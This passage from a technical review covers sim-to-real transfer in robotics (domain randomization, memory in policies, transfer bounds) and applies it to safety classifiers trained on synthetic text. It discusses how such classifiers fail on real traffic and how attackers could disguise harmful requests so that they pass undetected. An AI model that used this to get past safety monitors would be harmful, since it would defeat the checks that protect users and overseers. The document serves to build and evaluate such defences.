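The trials in the first four rows used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With those sensors, the best policy completed the scramble twice and ended a third trial one move short. It never completed the scramble when cameras had to supply the angles.

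Results were better with wider ranges, but the table can't show how much of the improvement the ranges caused. The policies trained for months also had more computing power, and the researchers kept improving the simulator and the network during training. The two policies trained for two weeks are directly comparable, and neither made much progress on the cube.

Better modelling made a large difference here as well. In the real hand, a tendon links the last two joints of each finger so that one bends before the other. The old simulator moved both by about the same amount. After the team modelled the tendon properly and recalibrated the joints, the average over ten trials on a simplified cube rose from 4.8 face turns to 14.3. All the results in the table come from the improved model.

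Akkaya and colleagues point out that automatic widening cannot randomize an effect that the simulator doesn't contain. They partly addressed this with a small neural network that altered the hand's commands and pushed the cube, using new random weights every episode. In transfer tests between simulators, it worked better than an opponent trained to make the policy fail, which they attribute to the random network's greater diversity. This makes sense for a physical hand, because its faults don't adapt to defeat the controller.

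### What memory adds

A policy without memory must respond to the same sensor reading in the same way whether the block is heavy or light, but one with memory can adjust its response to what has happened so far. In the joint example without delay, a controller with memory wouldn't need one cautious gain for all motors, because it could calculate $m$ by comparing its first command with the movement that followed, then remove the remaining error at the next step.

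OpenAI's policies used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from step to step. When Andrychowicz and colleagues trained in a simulator without randomization, a network without memory learned the block task just as well, but the LSTM did better once they added randomization. In 80% of cases, its internal state after five seconds was enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained it to store the block's size.

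On the real hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13 rotations, while two versions without memory had medians of 3.5 and 3. The team ran those trials at different times, which weakens the comparison. The later fall in the same policy's score shows how much a changed setup can matter.

Akkaya and colleagues found stronger evidence in 10,000 simulated trials with the cube. The policy's first flip took the longest, and later flips eventually took roughly four seconds each, about 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, its flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined. The policy's weights never changed, so the adjustment must have come from its memory.

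Training on wider ranges seems to improve this ability. A separate network predicted whether the block was larger than average with 68% accuracy from the memory of a block policy trained on narrow ranges, and with 83% accuracy from that of a policy trained on much wider ranges. But the policies were snapshots from different points in training, so longer training could explain part of the difference.

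### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Randomizing over a narrow range fails if the real value lies outside it. Tan and colleagues varied a simulated robot's inertia between 50% and 150% of its estimated value and found that controllers trained at a single value could perform much worse when the inertia changed. Randomized training produced steadier controllers, but they had a lower peak score and a lower average score across all the test worlds. The researchers concluded that engineers should randomize only when necessary, and they based most of their own ranges on measurements plus a small margin.

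Wide ranges also slow training. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about three years of simulated experience to teach the block task in one fixed world, and about 100 years to reach the same performance with everything randomized. Akkaya and colleagues used an automatic method that widens the ranges gradually, and compared it with training from the start at several of the widths it had reached. Training took longer with wider fixed ranges, and the gradual method was faster than all of them. They suspect that on a sufficiently hard task, a policy that starts with wide ranges would never learn, because it would almost never succeed and so would receive no useful reward.

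Some wide randomization ranges include impossible tasks. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, had a robot arm swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. When they randomized the sizes and the rope too widely, many of the simulated pegs were too big for the hole, and some ropes were too short to reach it. The researchers found that overly wide ranges either prevented the policy from learning or made it extremely cautious.

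More randomization can also be wasted effort. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), a study of walking quadrupeds, found that the commonly used kinds often add negligible robustness, and that the stiffness of the joint control and the choice of sensor inputs mattered more. It recommends using simulation to find the few properties that most affect performance, and modelling or randomizing only those. These properties differ between robots. The study identifies delay for the Minitaur and motor behaviour for ANYmal, another quadruped.

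### Choosing the difficult cases

Most randomized training draws uniformly from each range, so a policy may spend much of its time on worlds it has already mastered. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) keeps the range fixed and changes how often each part of it is sampled. The method runs the policy in an ordinary reference world and in randomized ones, and trains a second network to tell the two kinds of run apart. A sampling program is rewarded for proposing worlds whose runs that network can distinguish from the reference runs. As the policy improves in those worlds, the difference fades and the program moves on to others.

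In the simplest test, a simulated spacecraft had to land with engines of varying strength. A policy trained with uniform sampling did not learn to land with weak engines, even though the training range included them. A policy trained with active sampling did almost as well as one trained on a hand-picked range of weak engines.

Mehta and colleagues then moved policies for two tasks, reaching for a target and pushing a puck, to a small real arm. They trained five policies per method and gave each one 25 random goals, for a total of 125 attempts per method. They repeated this with different motor torques or puck friction. They describe the active method as similar to or better than uniform sampling, with less spread between results. They present the comparison only as a plot, and the smaller spread is its most consistent finding.

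The method has trouble distinguishing hard cases from impossible ones. When the researchers let the engine strength go as low as 6, the sampler concentrated on engines too weak to land with (those below about 8), and the resulting policies were degenerate. The uneven sampling still showed which part of the range was causing the problem before anyone tried the policy on a robot. Training recovered after the researchers raised the lower limit.

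### Using a few real trials to set the distribution

Automatic and active randomization both choose training environments by how the policy performs in simulation, so they can settle on a range of physics parameters that suits the policy but is centred on the wrong values for the real robot. Two other methods correct the distribution with a few runs on the real robot.

In the method of Chebotar and colleagues, called SimOpt, the parameters follow a bell-shaped distribution $p_\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ contains its averages and spreads. The researchers train a policy on the current distribution, run it a few times on the robot, and run the same policy in many simulated worlds. They then adjust $\phi$ to reduce the average mismatch $D$ between simulated and real recordings,

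$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of sensor readings from one run. They limit how far $\phi$ can move in one round, because the current policy is reliable only near the worlds it trained on. Then they train again. The method never needs a score from the real robot or a direct measurement of, say, the rope's stiffness. Policies for the peg task and for opening a cabinet drawer transferred to two different real arms after very few real trials. In a simulated version of the drawer task, updating the distribution led to successful transfer where the initial distribution alone did not.

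Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, ignore the recordings and use only the real score. Their method, BayRn, searches for

$$\phi^*=\arg\max_{\phi}\ J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

BayRn looks for the training distribution whose best policy scores highest on the real robot. Each guess at $\phi$ requires a full training run in simulation and several real trials. To keep the number of guesses low, BayRn fits a statistical model of how the real score depends on $\phi$, usually after five to ten initial guesses, and uses it to choose the next one. The researchers tested it on swinging up and balancing a pendulum, and on an arm that swings a ball on a string into a cup. They made 700 real runs across BayRn and the methods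 they compared it with. BayRn transferred both skills and required much less prior knowledge of the right parameters.

Nothing in BayRn steers it toward the true physics. In the joint example, it might select a simulated motor four times too strong. Training with that motor gives a gain of 0.25, which is right for a real joint with a delayed sensor, so the controller would work even though the simulator still had no delay. This depends on one of the available parameters happening to have the right side effect, and Muratore and colleagues restricted their search to physically plausible values.

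### Training on the failures themselves

Real failures can also show which cases the training data lacked. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that plan a series of actions by predicting the result of each one, for example that a push will leave a cup inside a box. When the observed result differs from the prediction, the robot's software rebuilds the scene in simulation and tries the same action there.

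If the action has the same outcome in simulation as in reality, the simulator was right and the prediction model was wrong, presumably because its training data didn't cover this situation. If the outcomes differ, the failure comes from the gap between simulation and reality. The method fixes only errors in the prediction model. It generates many simulated scenes that resemble the failure, chooses the actions whose outcomes the model is most uncertain about, and continues training on the results. The scenes can be crude because they only have to reproduce relations such as one object being inside another.

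Huang and colleagues report that this outperformed several other methods on transporting groups of objects, organizing a cramped shelf and arranging a tabletop. Its success is evidence for aiming data at known failures. They describe their approach as complementary to work on the simulation gap, so the result provides little evidence about physical effects that a simulator can't produce. The test that separates the two kinds of failure may be more widely useful, since more data from the same simulator can help with only one of them.

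### How engineers combine the repairs

Recent systems tend to use several of these methods together. *DexHOT* (2026), which trains a robot hand to move objects between configurations, still uses an LSTM policy and randomizes mass, friction and joint stiffness. It also applies random forces, and it delays sensor readings and commands by up to two control steps. To make early training easier, it starts with weak gravity and gradually increases it to full strength. Training runs in 524,288 simulated worlds at once, so the extra experience randomization requires is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2018.

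Engineers can sometimes learn a missing mechanism from recordings when nobody can write it down. He and Xu describe a 2019 system for ANYmal that replaced the motor equations with a neural network. Policies then transferred directly, including one for getting up after a fall. They also report that a drone that beat human racing champions combined simulated training with corrections from real flights. One quadruped adapts after deployment by estimating its current conditions from its recent movements and adjusting within a fraction of a second.

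According to He and Xu, choosing the ranges is still largely trial and error. Language models can now generate ranges, and in one system they matched human experts' ranges, but it is unclear whether this extends to choices that affect safety.

The repairs differ in how much real-world data they need. Giving a policy memory or automatically widening its randomization ranges requires no more data from the robot, but both methods only cover variations the simulator can already produce. Finding a mechanism the simulator lacks usually takes a measurement or a failed trial. Even the cube policy, which trained entirely in simulation, started from values the team had measured on the real hand.

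## The formal conditions for transfer without real data

Theorists have studied when a policy can transfer without real data. Their theorems describe idealized robots and classifiers, but the theorems' assumptions also apply to a generator of training messages.

### Reality as one of the simulated worlds

Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, write the hypothesis behind domain randomization as

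$$p(\xi_{\text{real}})>0.$$

The domain parameters of the real world must lie in the support of the training distribution. A parameter such as friction varies continuously, so any exact value has probability zero. In that case, training must put some probability on a region around the real value in which no policy's performance changes much.

This condition guarantees little by itself. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, work out what else a guarantee needs. They treat the simulator as a set of worlds, one of which is exactly the real one, though the engineer doesn't know which. Let $V^\pi$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in the real world over $H$ steps, and $V^*$ the most that any policy could expect there. They define the gap as

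$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^*-V^\pi.$$

Unlike the transfer gap, this measure compares the policy with the best possible one for the real world, so a policy that does badly in both simulation and reality has a large $\text{Gap}$.

They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward across the simulated worlds. The core of their proof is short. Suppose that some policy, not necessarily the trained one, falls short of the best possible reward by at most $C$ in every simulated world. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. No shortfall is negative, so the real world's contribution to that average can't exceed $C$ either. That contribution is the shortfall in the real world multiplied by $\nu$, the probability of drawing that world in training. Therefore

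$$\text{Gap}(\pi)\le \frac{C}{\nu}.$$

If the real world is one of 100 equally likely worlds, the guarantee is 100 times weaker than the average shortfall would suggest. (With continuous parameters, $\nu$ is the probability of drawing a world close to the real one, and the bound gains a small term for the remaining distance.)

Chen and colleagues give an example in which randomization fails even though the real world is among the simulated ones. A robot has two actions. The first gives half a point per step in every world. The second gives less than a quarter of a point in every world but one, where it gives a full point. With $4H+5$ equally likely worlds, trying the second action even once loses more on average than it could gain, so the trained policy never tries it. If the exceptional world is the real one, the policy earns half a point less than it could at every step. A classifier trained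 to minimize average loss can similarly misclassify a rare kind of message that looks like a common kind with the opposite label.

### Why the guarantee depends on memory

The bound is only useful if $C$ is small, and that often requires a policy with memory. Suppose a robot can pull one of two levers at each step, and only one of them dispenses a coin. The left lever works in half the simulated worlds and the right lever in the other half. A policy without memory gets half the coins on average, so it loses $H/2$ over the task. A policy with memory pulls one lever, sees whether a coin appears, and then keeps pulling the lever that works. It loses half a coin on average, however long the task lasts.

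For $M$ equally likely worlds and a policy with memory, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Gap}=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right).$$

Here $D$ bounds the average number of steps a suitable policy needs to get from any state to any other. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in at least one situation, the total loss grows only with a power of $\log H$, because the policy can identify which world it is in.

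They also prove that for any policy, some set of $M$ worlds produces a gap of at least order $\sqrt{DMH}$. Both the upper and lower limits grow with $M$, so adding simulated worlds weakens the guarantee unless one of them matches the real world and the set had no match before.

The requirement on $D$ means that mistakes must be reversible. Chen and colleagues describe a robot that has to choose one of $M$ doors at the start and cannot go back. Only one door leads to a reward, and the right door differs between worlds. Memory doesn't help because the robot sees nothing informative before it chooses. It picks the wrong door with probability $1-1/M$ and then earns nothing for the rest of the task.

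A classifier doesn't learn from the consequences of its verdicts, so its input has to contain all the information it needs. For example, "How much would be enough?" is harmless after a question about icing a cake but alarming after one about drugging someone's drink. A classifier that receives only the last message can't distinguish these cases, however many styles it was trained on.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a cart that balances a pole, points out that the known bounds all seem to require a finite set of actions, while most robots control continuous quantities. In this respect the theory suits safety classifiers better than robots, because a classifier usually has only two possible verdicts.

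### Simulators that are close but wrong

Chen and colleagues assume that one of the simulated worlds is exactly right. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when every simulator is only nearly right. Its policies must maximize reward while keeping an expected cost within a fixed budget.

In their counterexample, an agent makes a single choice and then stays in one of two final states forever. One state pays a reward and incurs a cost at every step, and the other does neither. If the simulators are off by one percentage point, the chances of ending up in the costly state are:

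| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| In every simulator | 51% | 50% |
| In reality | 52% | 51% |

The budget allows a 51% chance. Training chooses action A, which earns more and exactly meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it in reality, where only action B is safe. The same construction works for any error above zero, so even a very close simulation does not guarantee safety.

As and colleagues blame both averaging and the mismatch between simulation and reality. In this example the mismatch causes all the harm, because the simulators have identical probabilities and averaging them changes nothing. But averaging can cause harm without any mismatch. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine simulated worlds and 5 in a tenth. Its average cost is 0.5, which satisfies a budget of 1. If the real world matches the tenth exactly, the policy's cost is five times the budget.

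The policy in the counterexample exceeds its budget by only one point, and a large enough safety margin would prevent this. As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term proportional to the mismatch. Their method creates a margin by adding a penalty wherever the randomized simulators' predictions of what happens next differ. On a real race car and a real quadruped, it kept costs within a budget that ordinary domain randomization exceeded. But the difference between predictions is only a proxy for the mismatch. If every simulator lacks the same mechanism, their predictions can match and still be wrong, and the supporting analysis assumes that reality is close to the simulated average.

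A developer who sets a threshold to flag exactly 0.1% of harmless synthetic messages has no margin either. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of harmless messages in real traffic and in the synthetic data. For any classifier,

$$\big|\text{FPR}_{\text{real}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{synthetic}}\big|\le \text{TV}(P,Q),$$

where $\text{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of messages. A distance of 0.001 is tiny, but it could raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% and double the number of false alarms. The same distance between real and synthetic attacks could lower a detection rate of 95% only to 94.9%. Small mismatches are therefore much more dangerous for false alarms than for missed attacks. Missed attacks become a serious problem when the mismatch is large, and attackers have a reason to make it large.

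### Classifiers trained on generated data

The robot theorems concern policies that act over many steps. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study a two-label classifier directly. They assume that real and synthetic examples follow the same labelling rule, so a given message is equally likely to count as harmful in either set, and that the sets differ only in how often each message appears.

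Suppose the generator covers everything in real traffic, and no message is more than $K$ times as common there as in the synthetic data. A classifier's excess error is its error rate above that of the best possible classifier. Each mistake counts at most $K$ times as much in real traffic, so

$$\text{excess error}_{\text{real}}\le K\cdot\text{excess error}_{\text{synthetic}}.$$

Odunlami and colleagues prove that learning from synthetic examples then succeeds at the same rate as learning from real ones, up to a constant factor. $K$ has the same role as $1/\nu$ in the robot bound. If one kind of harmless message makes up 1% of harmless real traffic but only 0.01% of the harmless synthetic data, flagging every such message adds 0.01 percentage points to a classifier's false-positive rate on synthetic data but 1 point on real traffic.

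For text, the bare support condition is almost always met, because a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible message some probability. The condition is still almost useless, because many real messages have such a small probability that they would never appear in a training set of any practical size. In practice, the support has to be limited to messages that the generator produces reasonably often.

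The guarantee no longer holds when part of the real distribution has zero probability in training. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model can then be nearly perfect on synthetic data and as wrong as possible on the uncovered part. Unlimited synthetic data doesn't help, because nothing in it distinguishes this model from a good one. Having synthetic examples close to the real ones doesn't help either. If the synthetic examples sit at even-numbered points on a line and the real ones at odd-numbered points, the two sets share no example however finely spaced the points are, and a flexible model can switch its answer from each point to the next.

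They restore a guarantee by limiting how quickly the answer can change. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score, positive for harmful, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Let $f^*$ and $L^*$ be the same quantities for the true log-odds that a message is harmful. If the classifier is right about a synthetic example $x$, it is also right about everything within a distance of

$$r(x)=\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\},$$

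because neither the score nor the true answer can change sign within that distance. The excess error on real data is then at most the share of real examples that lie outside all of these neighbourhoods.

Smoothness is a strong assumption for safety labels. In Wu and Wei's pairs of requests, replacing "twenty pound notes" with "stage money" reverses the label. If distance is the number of changed words, $L^*$ is large and the neighbourhoods are tiny. The guarantee is more plausible if distance is measured between a model's internal activations, provided the two requests have activations that are far apart.

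Odunlami and colleagues also tested how realistic the bad cases are. They had a model write captions for 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, then used four image generators to recreate the photographs from the captions. A classifier could tell photographs from generated images almost perfectly, which suggests that the two distributions barely overlap. They then trained a network on generated images with correct labels and photographs with wrong ones. Its error rate was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs, and no test on generated images alone would have revealed the failure on photographs.

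That network shows what can happen, but it isn't typical. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 different architectures on generated images alone, the ones that did better on generated images also tended to do better on photographs ($r^2$ was as high as 0.92 for one generator). This correlation doesn't mean the two error rates were similar. They credit the built-in tendencies of neural networks, but leave open why the typical case is so much better than the worst one.

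The direction of the mismatch matters too. In a simpler experiment with points in a plane, the synthetic data moved gradually away from the real data. Moving it across the boundary between the classes removed one class from training, and the error quickly rose to chance. When it moved along the boundary, both classes remained and the median error stayed well below chance even after the synthetic and real data no longer overlapped, though individual runs varied widely. This partly supports the style hypothesis, since unrealistic wording that leaves the label unchanged is a shift along the boundary.

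### A worked example with style and length

Suppose half of all messages are harmful, and a classifier receives two features of each message. The content feature matches the label 90% of the time, both in synthetic data and in deployment. The style feature matches the label 99% of the time in synthetic data, because the generator writes harmful requests in a distinctive way, but only 50% of the time in deployment. The features are independent given the label.

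The best possible classifier for the synthetic data gives each feature a weight that depends on how often it matches the label. For a feature that matches with probability $p$, the weight is

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The classifier adds up the weights for each class and picks the class with the larger total. Content has a weight of 2.2 and style 4.6, so the classifier follows style whenever the two disagree. It scores 99% on synthetic data and 50% in deployment, although content alone would score 90% in both settings.

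Randomizing style reduces its match to 50% and its weight to zero. The classifier then follows content and scores 90% in both places. There is no transfer gap, as the style hypothesis predicts. (It still flags 10% of harmless messages, far too many for real traffic.)

Suppose the classifier also sees message length, which is not randomized. Length matches the label 95% of the time in synthetic data but is uninformative in deployment. The classifier gives it a weight of 2.9, more than it gives content, so length determines its predictions and accuracy falls from 95% on synthetic data to 50% in deployment.

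| Synthetic training data | What decides the verdict | Synthetic accuracy | Deployed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style matches 99% | Style | 99% | 50% |
| Style randomized | Content | 90% | 90% |
| Style randomized, length matches 95% | Length | 95% | 50% |
| Style matches 99%, length matches 95% | Majority of the three features | 99.4% | 70% |
| Style and length randomized | Content | 90% | 90% |

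The fourth row shows that randomizing style alone can make a classifier worse, even though style is the biggest shortcut. When style and length are both misleading, neither outweighs the other two features combined, so the classifier chooses the label that at least two of the three features indicate. Content therefore still has some influence, and deployed accuracy is 70%. When only style is randomized, length alone determines the label, and accuracy drops to 50%. This result depends on these particular numbers.

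Weak shortcuts can also add up. Suppose three features each match the label 70% of the time in synthetic data and are uninformative in deployment. Each has a weight of only 0.85, but together they outweigh content. The classifier scores 91% on synthetic data and 80% in deployment.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a related result for networks that learn without labels, by giving altered versions of the same picture the same internal representation. Under some technical conditions, the representation keeps the content and discards the style if the content never changes and every style variable has some chance of changing. In this framework, anything that never changes counts as content, whatever the designer intended.

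They also trained networks on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object. With only tight cropping, resizing and flipping, the representation captured the background colour perfectly but identified the object only 14% of the time, which is chance. After they added colour distortion, it identified the object 100% of the time and contained almost no information about the background. A classifier trained with labels is less prone to this problem, because training doesn't reward it for using a constant feature that doesn't predict the label.

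The worked example also assumes that content stays equally informative after deployment. If attackers learn to disguise half of their requests so that the content feature always reads as harmless, the share of attacks the classifier catches falls from 90% to 45%, even with style and length randomized. Its false-positive rate stays at 10%.

### What real data can check

Real data can reveal whether the assumptions hold, and sometimes correct them. Leibovich and colleagues reason that if the real world is just one more variation, real observations should not be unusual for a network trained on randomized simulations. They scored 60 grasping policies by how unusual a few dozen real camera images were for each one. The score was sensitive to the details of the method, but combining it with performance in unseen simulated worlds ranked the policies more accurately than either measure alone.

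Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that fits the training distribution to recordings from the real system. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as recordings accumulate, if the simulator can reproduce reality and the recordings include situations in which the parameters matter. By the argument behind Chen and colleagues' bound, the gap is at most $2C$ when the distribution puts half its probability on the real world, compared with $MC$ when $M$ worlds are equally likely. If no simulated world matches reality, the method selects the one that fits the recordings best.

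### Six conditions

Together, the theorems and counterexamples give six conditions for testing the style hypothesis.

1. Labels survive the variation. Rewording a request must not change whether it is harmful, and the synthetic labels must follow the rule that the developer would apply to real messages.
2. Reality lies in the support. The generator must produce messages like the real ones often enough for the classifier to learn from them.
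3. No relevant mechanism is missing. Wider variation in style can't help if real messages differ in something the generator never varies, such as length in the worked example.
4. The model sees enough context. The text that the classifier reads must contain the information that determines the label.
5. Real data can check the result. A classifier might transfer without such a check, but its developer would have no way of knowing, since a good score on synthetic data is compatible with almost any score on real traffic.
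6. The target does not react. Each of these proofs treats the real world as fixed, but attackers can change their messages once a classifier starts blocking them.

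## Varying the style of synthetic text: methods and measured gains

A language model that receives the same instruction thousands of times produces outputs that cluster around typical responses. *BARRED* (2026), which presents a method for training classifiers on custom policies, calls this mode collapse. Developers have several ways to make the outputs more varied. Some change only the style of a message, but many also change its content, and a few change the attack structure, so it's hard to tell from published results how much style contributes.

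### Ways to vary generated text

Attribute-controlled prompting is the method closest to a robot simulator's random draws. The developer lists properties of a message and several possible values for each, then randomly draws one value per property and writes those values into the prompt. For example, one draw might produce a prompt for an angry message of about 50 words in German.

The choice of properties to vary matters a good deal. *Privasis* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates records containing private information. In a 500-record test, removing the attributes for record type and format sharply reduced the variety of meaning in the records, even though the pipeline still had a separate component for preserving diversity. Those attributes determine the sort of document generated, so this result is little evidence about the effect of varying tone or wording.

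Personas control style more loosely. The developer describes an imaginary person and asks the generator to write as that person would. This changes content as well as style, because a nurse and a teenager ask about different things and write differently. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* that personas increase the variety of words in generated text, especially with larger models, but that more detailed descriptions add little. They also found synthetic prompts significantly less diverse than prompts written by people.

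Personas are also useful for safety data. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), which generates harmful comments for testing, personas increased diversity with every generator model tried. The effect was substantial for GPT-4o, whose output without personas had little variety because the model often refused. *Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover the whole range of possible users rather than the average one. The paper notes that this can bring out hostile and antisocial personas that a model's training normally suppresses. A safety classifier needs examples of such people.

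A developer can also rewrite finished messages by paraphrasing or translating them. The training set in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) contains a million user queries, half safe and half unsafe. Of these, 200,000 are paraphrases and the rest are newly generated. A good paraphrase changes only the style, so it can't add a request that the original set lacked. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained models to rewrite generated messages in a more human style, and one of these models altered the user's intent in 7.4% of cases. In all but one of their comparisons, rewriting helped their classifiers less than naming a style in the original prompt.

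Other developers vary the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. This changes the context of the user's words without changing the words themselves. It can also change the label, because a question about lethal doses has a different meaning in a hospital's chatbot than in a general one.

Finally, a developer can use several generator models, so that one model's stylistic patterns don't run through the whole dataset. In practice, developers often choose generators unsystematically. Practitioners interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) chose models by immediate need and availability, and some doubted that synthetic data could closely resemble real data. Both Abbasiantaeb and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues used a single OpenAI model to write their training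 text, so their data contains only that model's version of each style.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from measuring the generated text, for example by counting distinct words, rather than from training a classifier on it. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) checked whether such measurements predict anything useful. They produced bad chatbot replies by activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push its output toward a behaviour such as sycophancy. They then replaced the bad replies in existing training sets with the steered ones, trained 112 detectors, and tested them on the original test data.

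Stronger steering generally produced replies that showed the behaviour more clearly but were more alike. Detectors trained on the clearest examples were often worse. For replies that contradicted their source documents, the correlation between clarity and the detector's AUROC was −0.57. A combined score for clarity and coherence was almost uncorrelated with AUROC (−0.05). Adding a measure of diversity raised the correlation to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure. With 28 detectors per behaviour, correlations that small could be due to chance. Diversity probably matters, but a diversity score can't replace testing the detector.

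### Attribute-controlled generation since 2023

*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) popularized attribute control. At the time, most developers used prompts that named only the class, such as a request for a news article about the federal budget. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT suggest attributes to vary and values for each, then chose the best suggestions by hand. For news articles, they chose subtopic, location, length and writing style.

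The plain prompt produced a narrow dataset. An estimated 68% of its news articles were about North America and 0.7% were about Africa, according to a separate classifier. The real articles also leaned heavily toward North America, so drawing locations evenly made the synthetic data less like the real data in this respect. Classifiers trained on the evenly drawn data still performed better, much as object detectors did when trained with unrealistic random textures.

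Yu and colleagues generated as many examples as each real training set contained and trained the same small language model, BERT, on each version. They tested it on real text:

| Text to classify | Plain prompt | Random attributes | Real training data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% | 35% |
| Reddit posts | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% | 32% |
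| StackExchange questions | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% | 25% |

The gain was about 6 to 10 percentage points in every case, but the remaining gap was much larger for text by ordinary people than for professional journalism. Chatbot users presumably write more like Reddit posters than newspaper reporters. With 5% of the budget for generated text, prompts with random attributes matched or beat the plain prompt with the full budget.

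In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute and let the others vary, and accuracy usually fell. They then generated a dataset with every attribute fixed at the value that had scored best on its own. This dataset did clearly worse than one with random values, so the benefit came from the variation rather than from a few good settings.

Some of the gain came from removing attribute values that could change the label. A subtopic such as the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers could belong to "economy" or "international business", so Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT find and remove ambiguous subtopics. For Amazon reviews, random attributes without this filter gained 4.3 points over the plain prompt, and the filter added another 4.4, about half of the total gain.

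The study can't isolate the effect of style because it also varied content, such as subtopic, location and product name. The vocabulary also stayed narrow despite the random attributes. The generated news articles contained 21,400 different words, compared with 20,600 under the plain prompt and 70,800 in the real articles.

### Style against topic on production messages

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues separated the two kinds of attribute. Their classifiers sort messages to a trip-planning chatbot by what the user wants, and the test messages came from the working product. For each version of the training data they generated 1,000 dialogues with the same sequences of intents, and trained two small language models. The accuracies were:

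| Varied in the training data | Llama-3.2-1B | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| Topic | 71.5% | 59.5% |
| Style | 75.1% | 66.2% |
| Topic and style | 72.2% | 67.1% |
| Human-written training data | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Varying style alone closed half of the gap to human-written data for Llama but only about an eighth for DistilRoBERTa. Varying topic helped one model and hurt the other. These fractions are rough because the human-written set differed in size from the synthetic ones.

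Accuracy also understates the value of synthetic data when classes are imbalanced. More than half of the human-written training examples were in one class, and four classes had fewer than 35 examples each. On macro F1, which weights every class equally, Llama scored 0.763 when trained on style-varied synthetic text and 0.728 when trained on human-written text. A generator can produce as many examples of a rare class as the developer wants, which is useful in safety work because attacks are the rare class.

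Varying style mattered less on a public dataset of similar dialogues, where it raised Llama's accuracy from 74.8% to 78.1%. A limited number of trained workers wrote those dialogues. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues suggest that style matters more in a real product because its users come from many regions, languages and educational backgrounds.

Another of their experiments shows how easily a classifier can learn to recognize machine-written text. They trained one classifier with synthetic examples for every class, and another with synthetic examples for two classes and human-written examples for the rest. The average F1 score on those two classes was 0.84 for the first classifier and 0.38 for the second. Apparently the second classifier had learned to assign anything in the language model's usual style to one of the two synthetic classes, and real messages from those classes didn't have that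 style. A safety developer who combines generated attacks with logged harmless conversations creates the same problem. The classifier can separate the training data by whether a person or a model wrote each message, and it will then miss attacks written by people.

### Probes trained on randomized style

Among safety-related studies, McKenzie and colleagues followed the recipe for style randomization most closely. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, about the same subject area and the same sort of people. In one pair, a teacher and students were beside a polluted sea in the first situation and beside a school compost bin in the second. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, using the same style instructions for both. Because the two messages in a pair were supposed to share a style, style should carry almost no information about the label.

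The instructions varied four properties:

- **Tone:** casual, overly polite, angry or vulnerable.
- **Language:** English, French, German or Hindi, with about 60% of the messages in English.
- **Length:** roughly 20, 50, 100 or 200 words.
- **Format:** a question, a prompt to a chatbot, a response to the situation, a third-person statement or a statement from a character's perspective.

The situations also covered dozens of topics, more than a dozen kinds of user, and more than a dozen kinds of possible harm. After removing ambiguous examples, the researchers had 8,000 messages.

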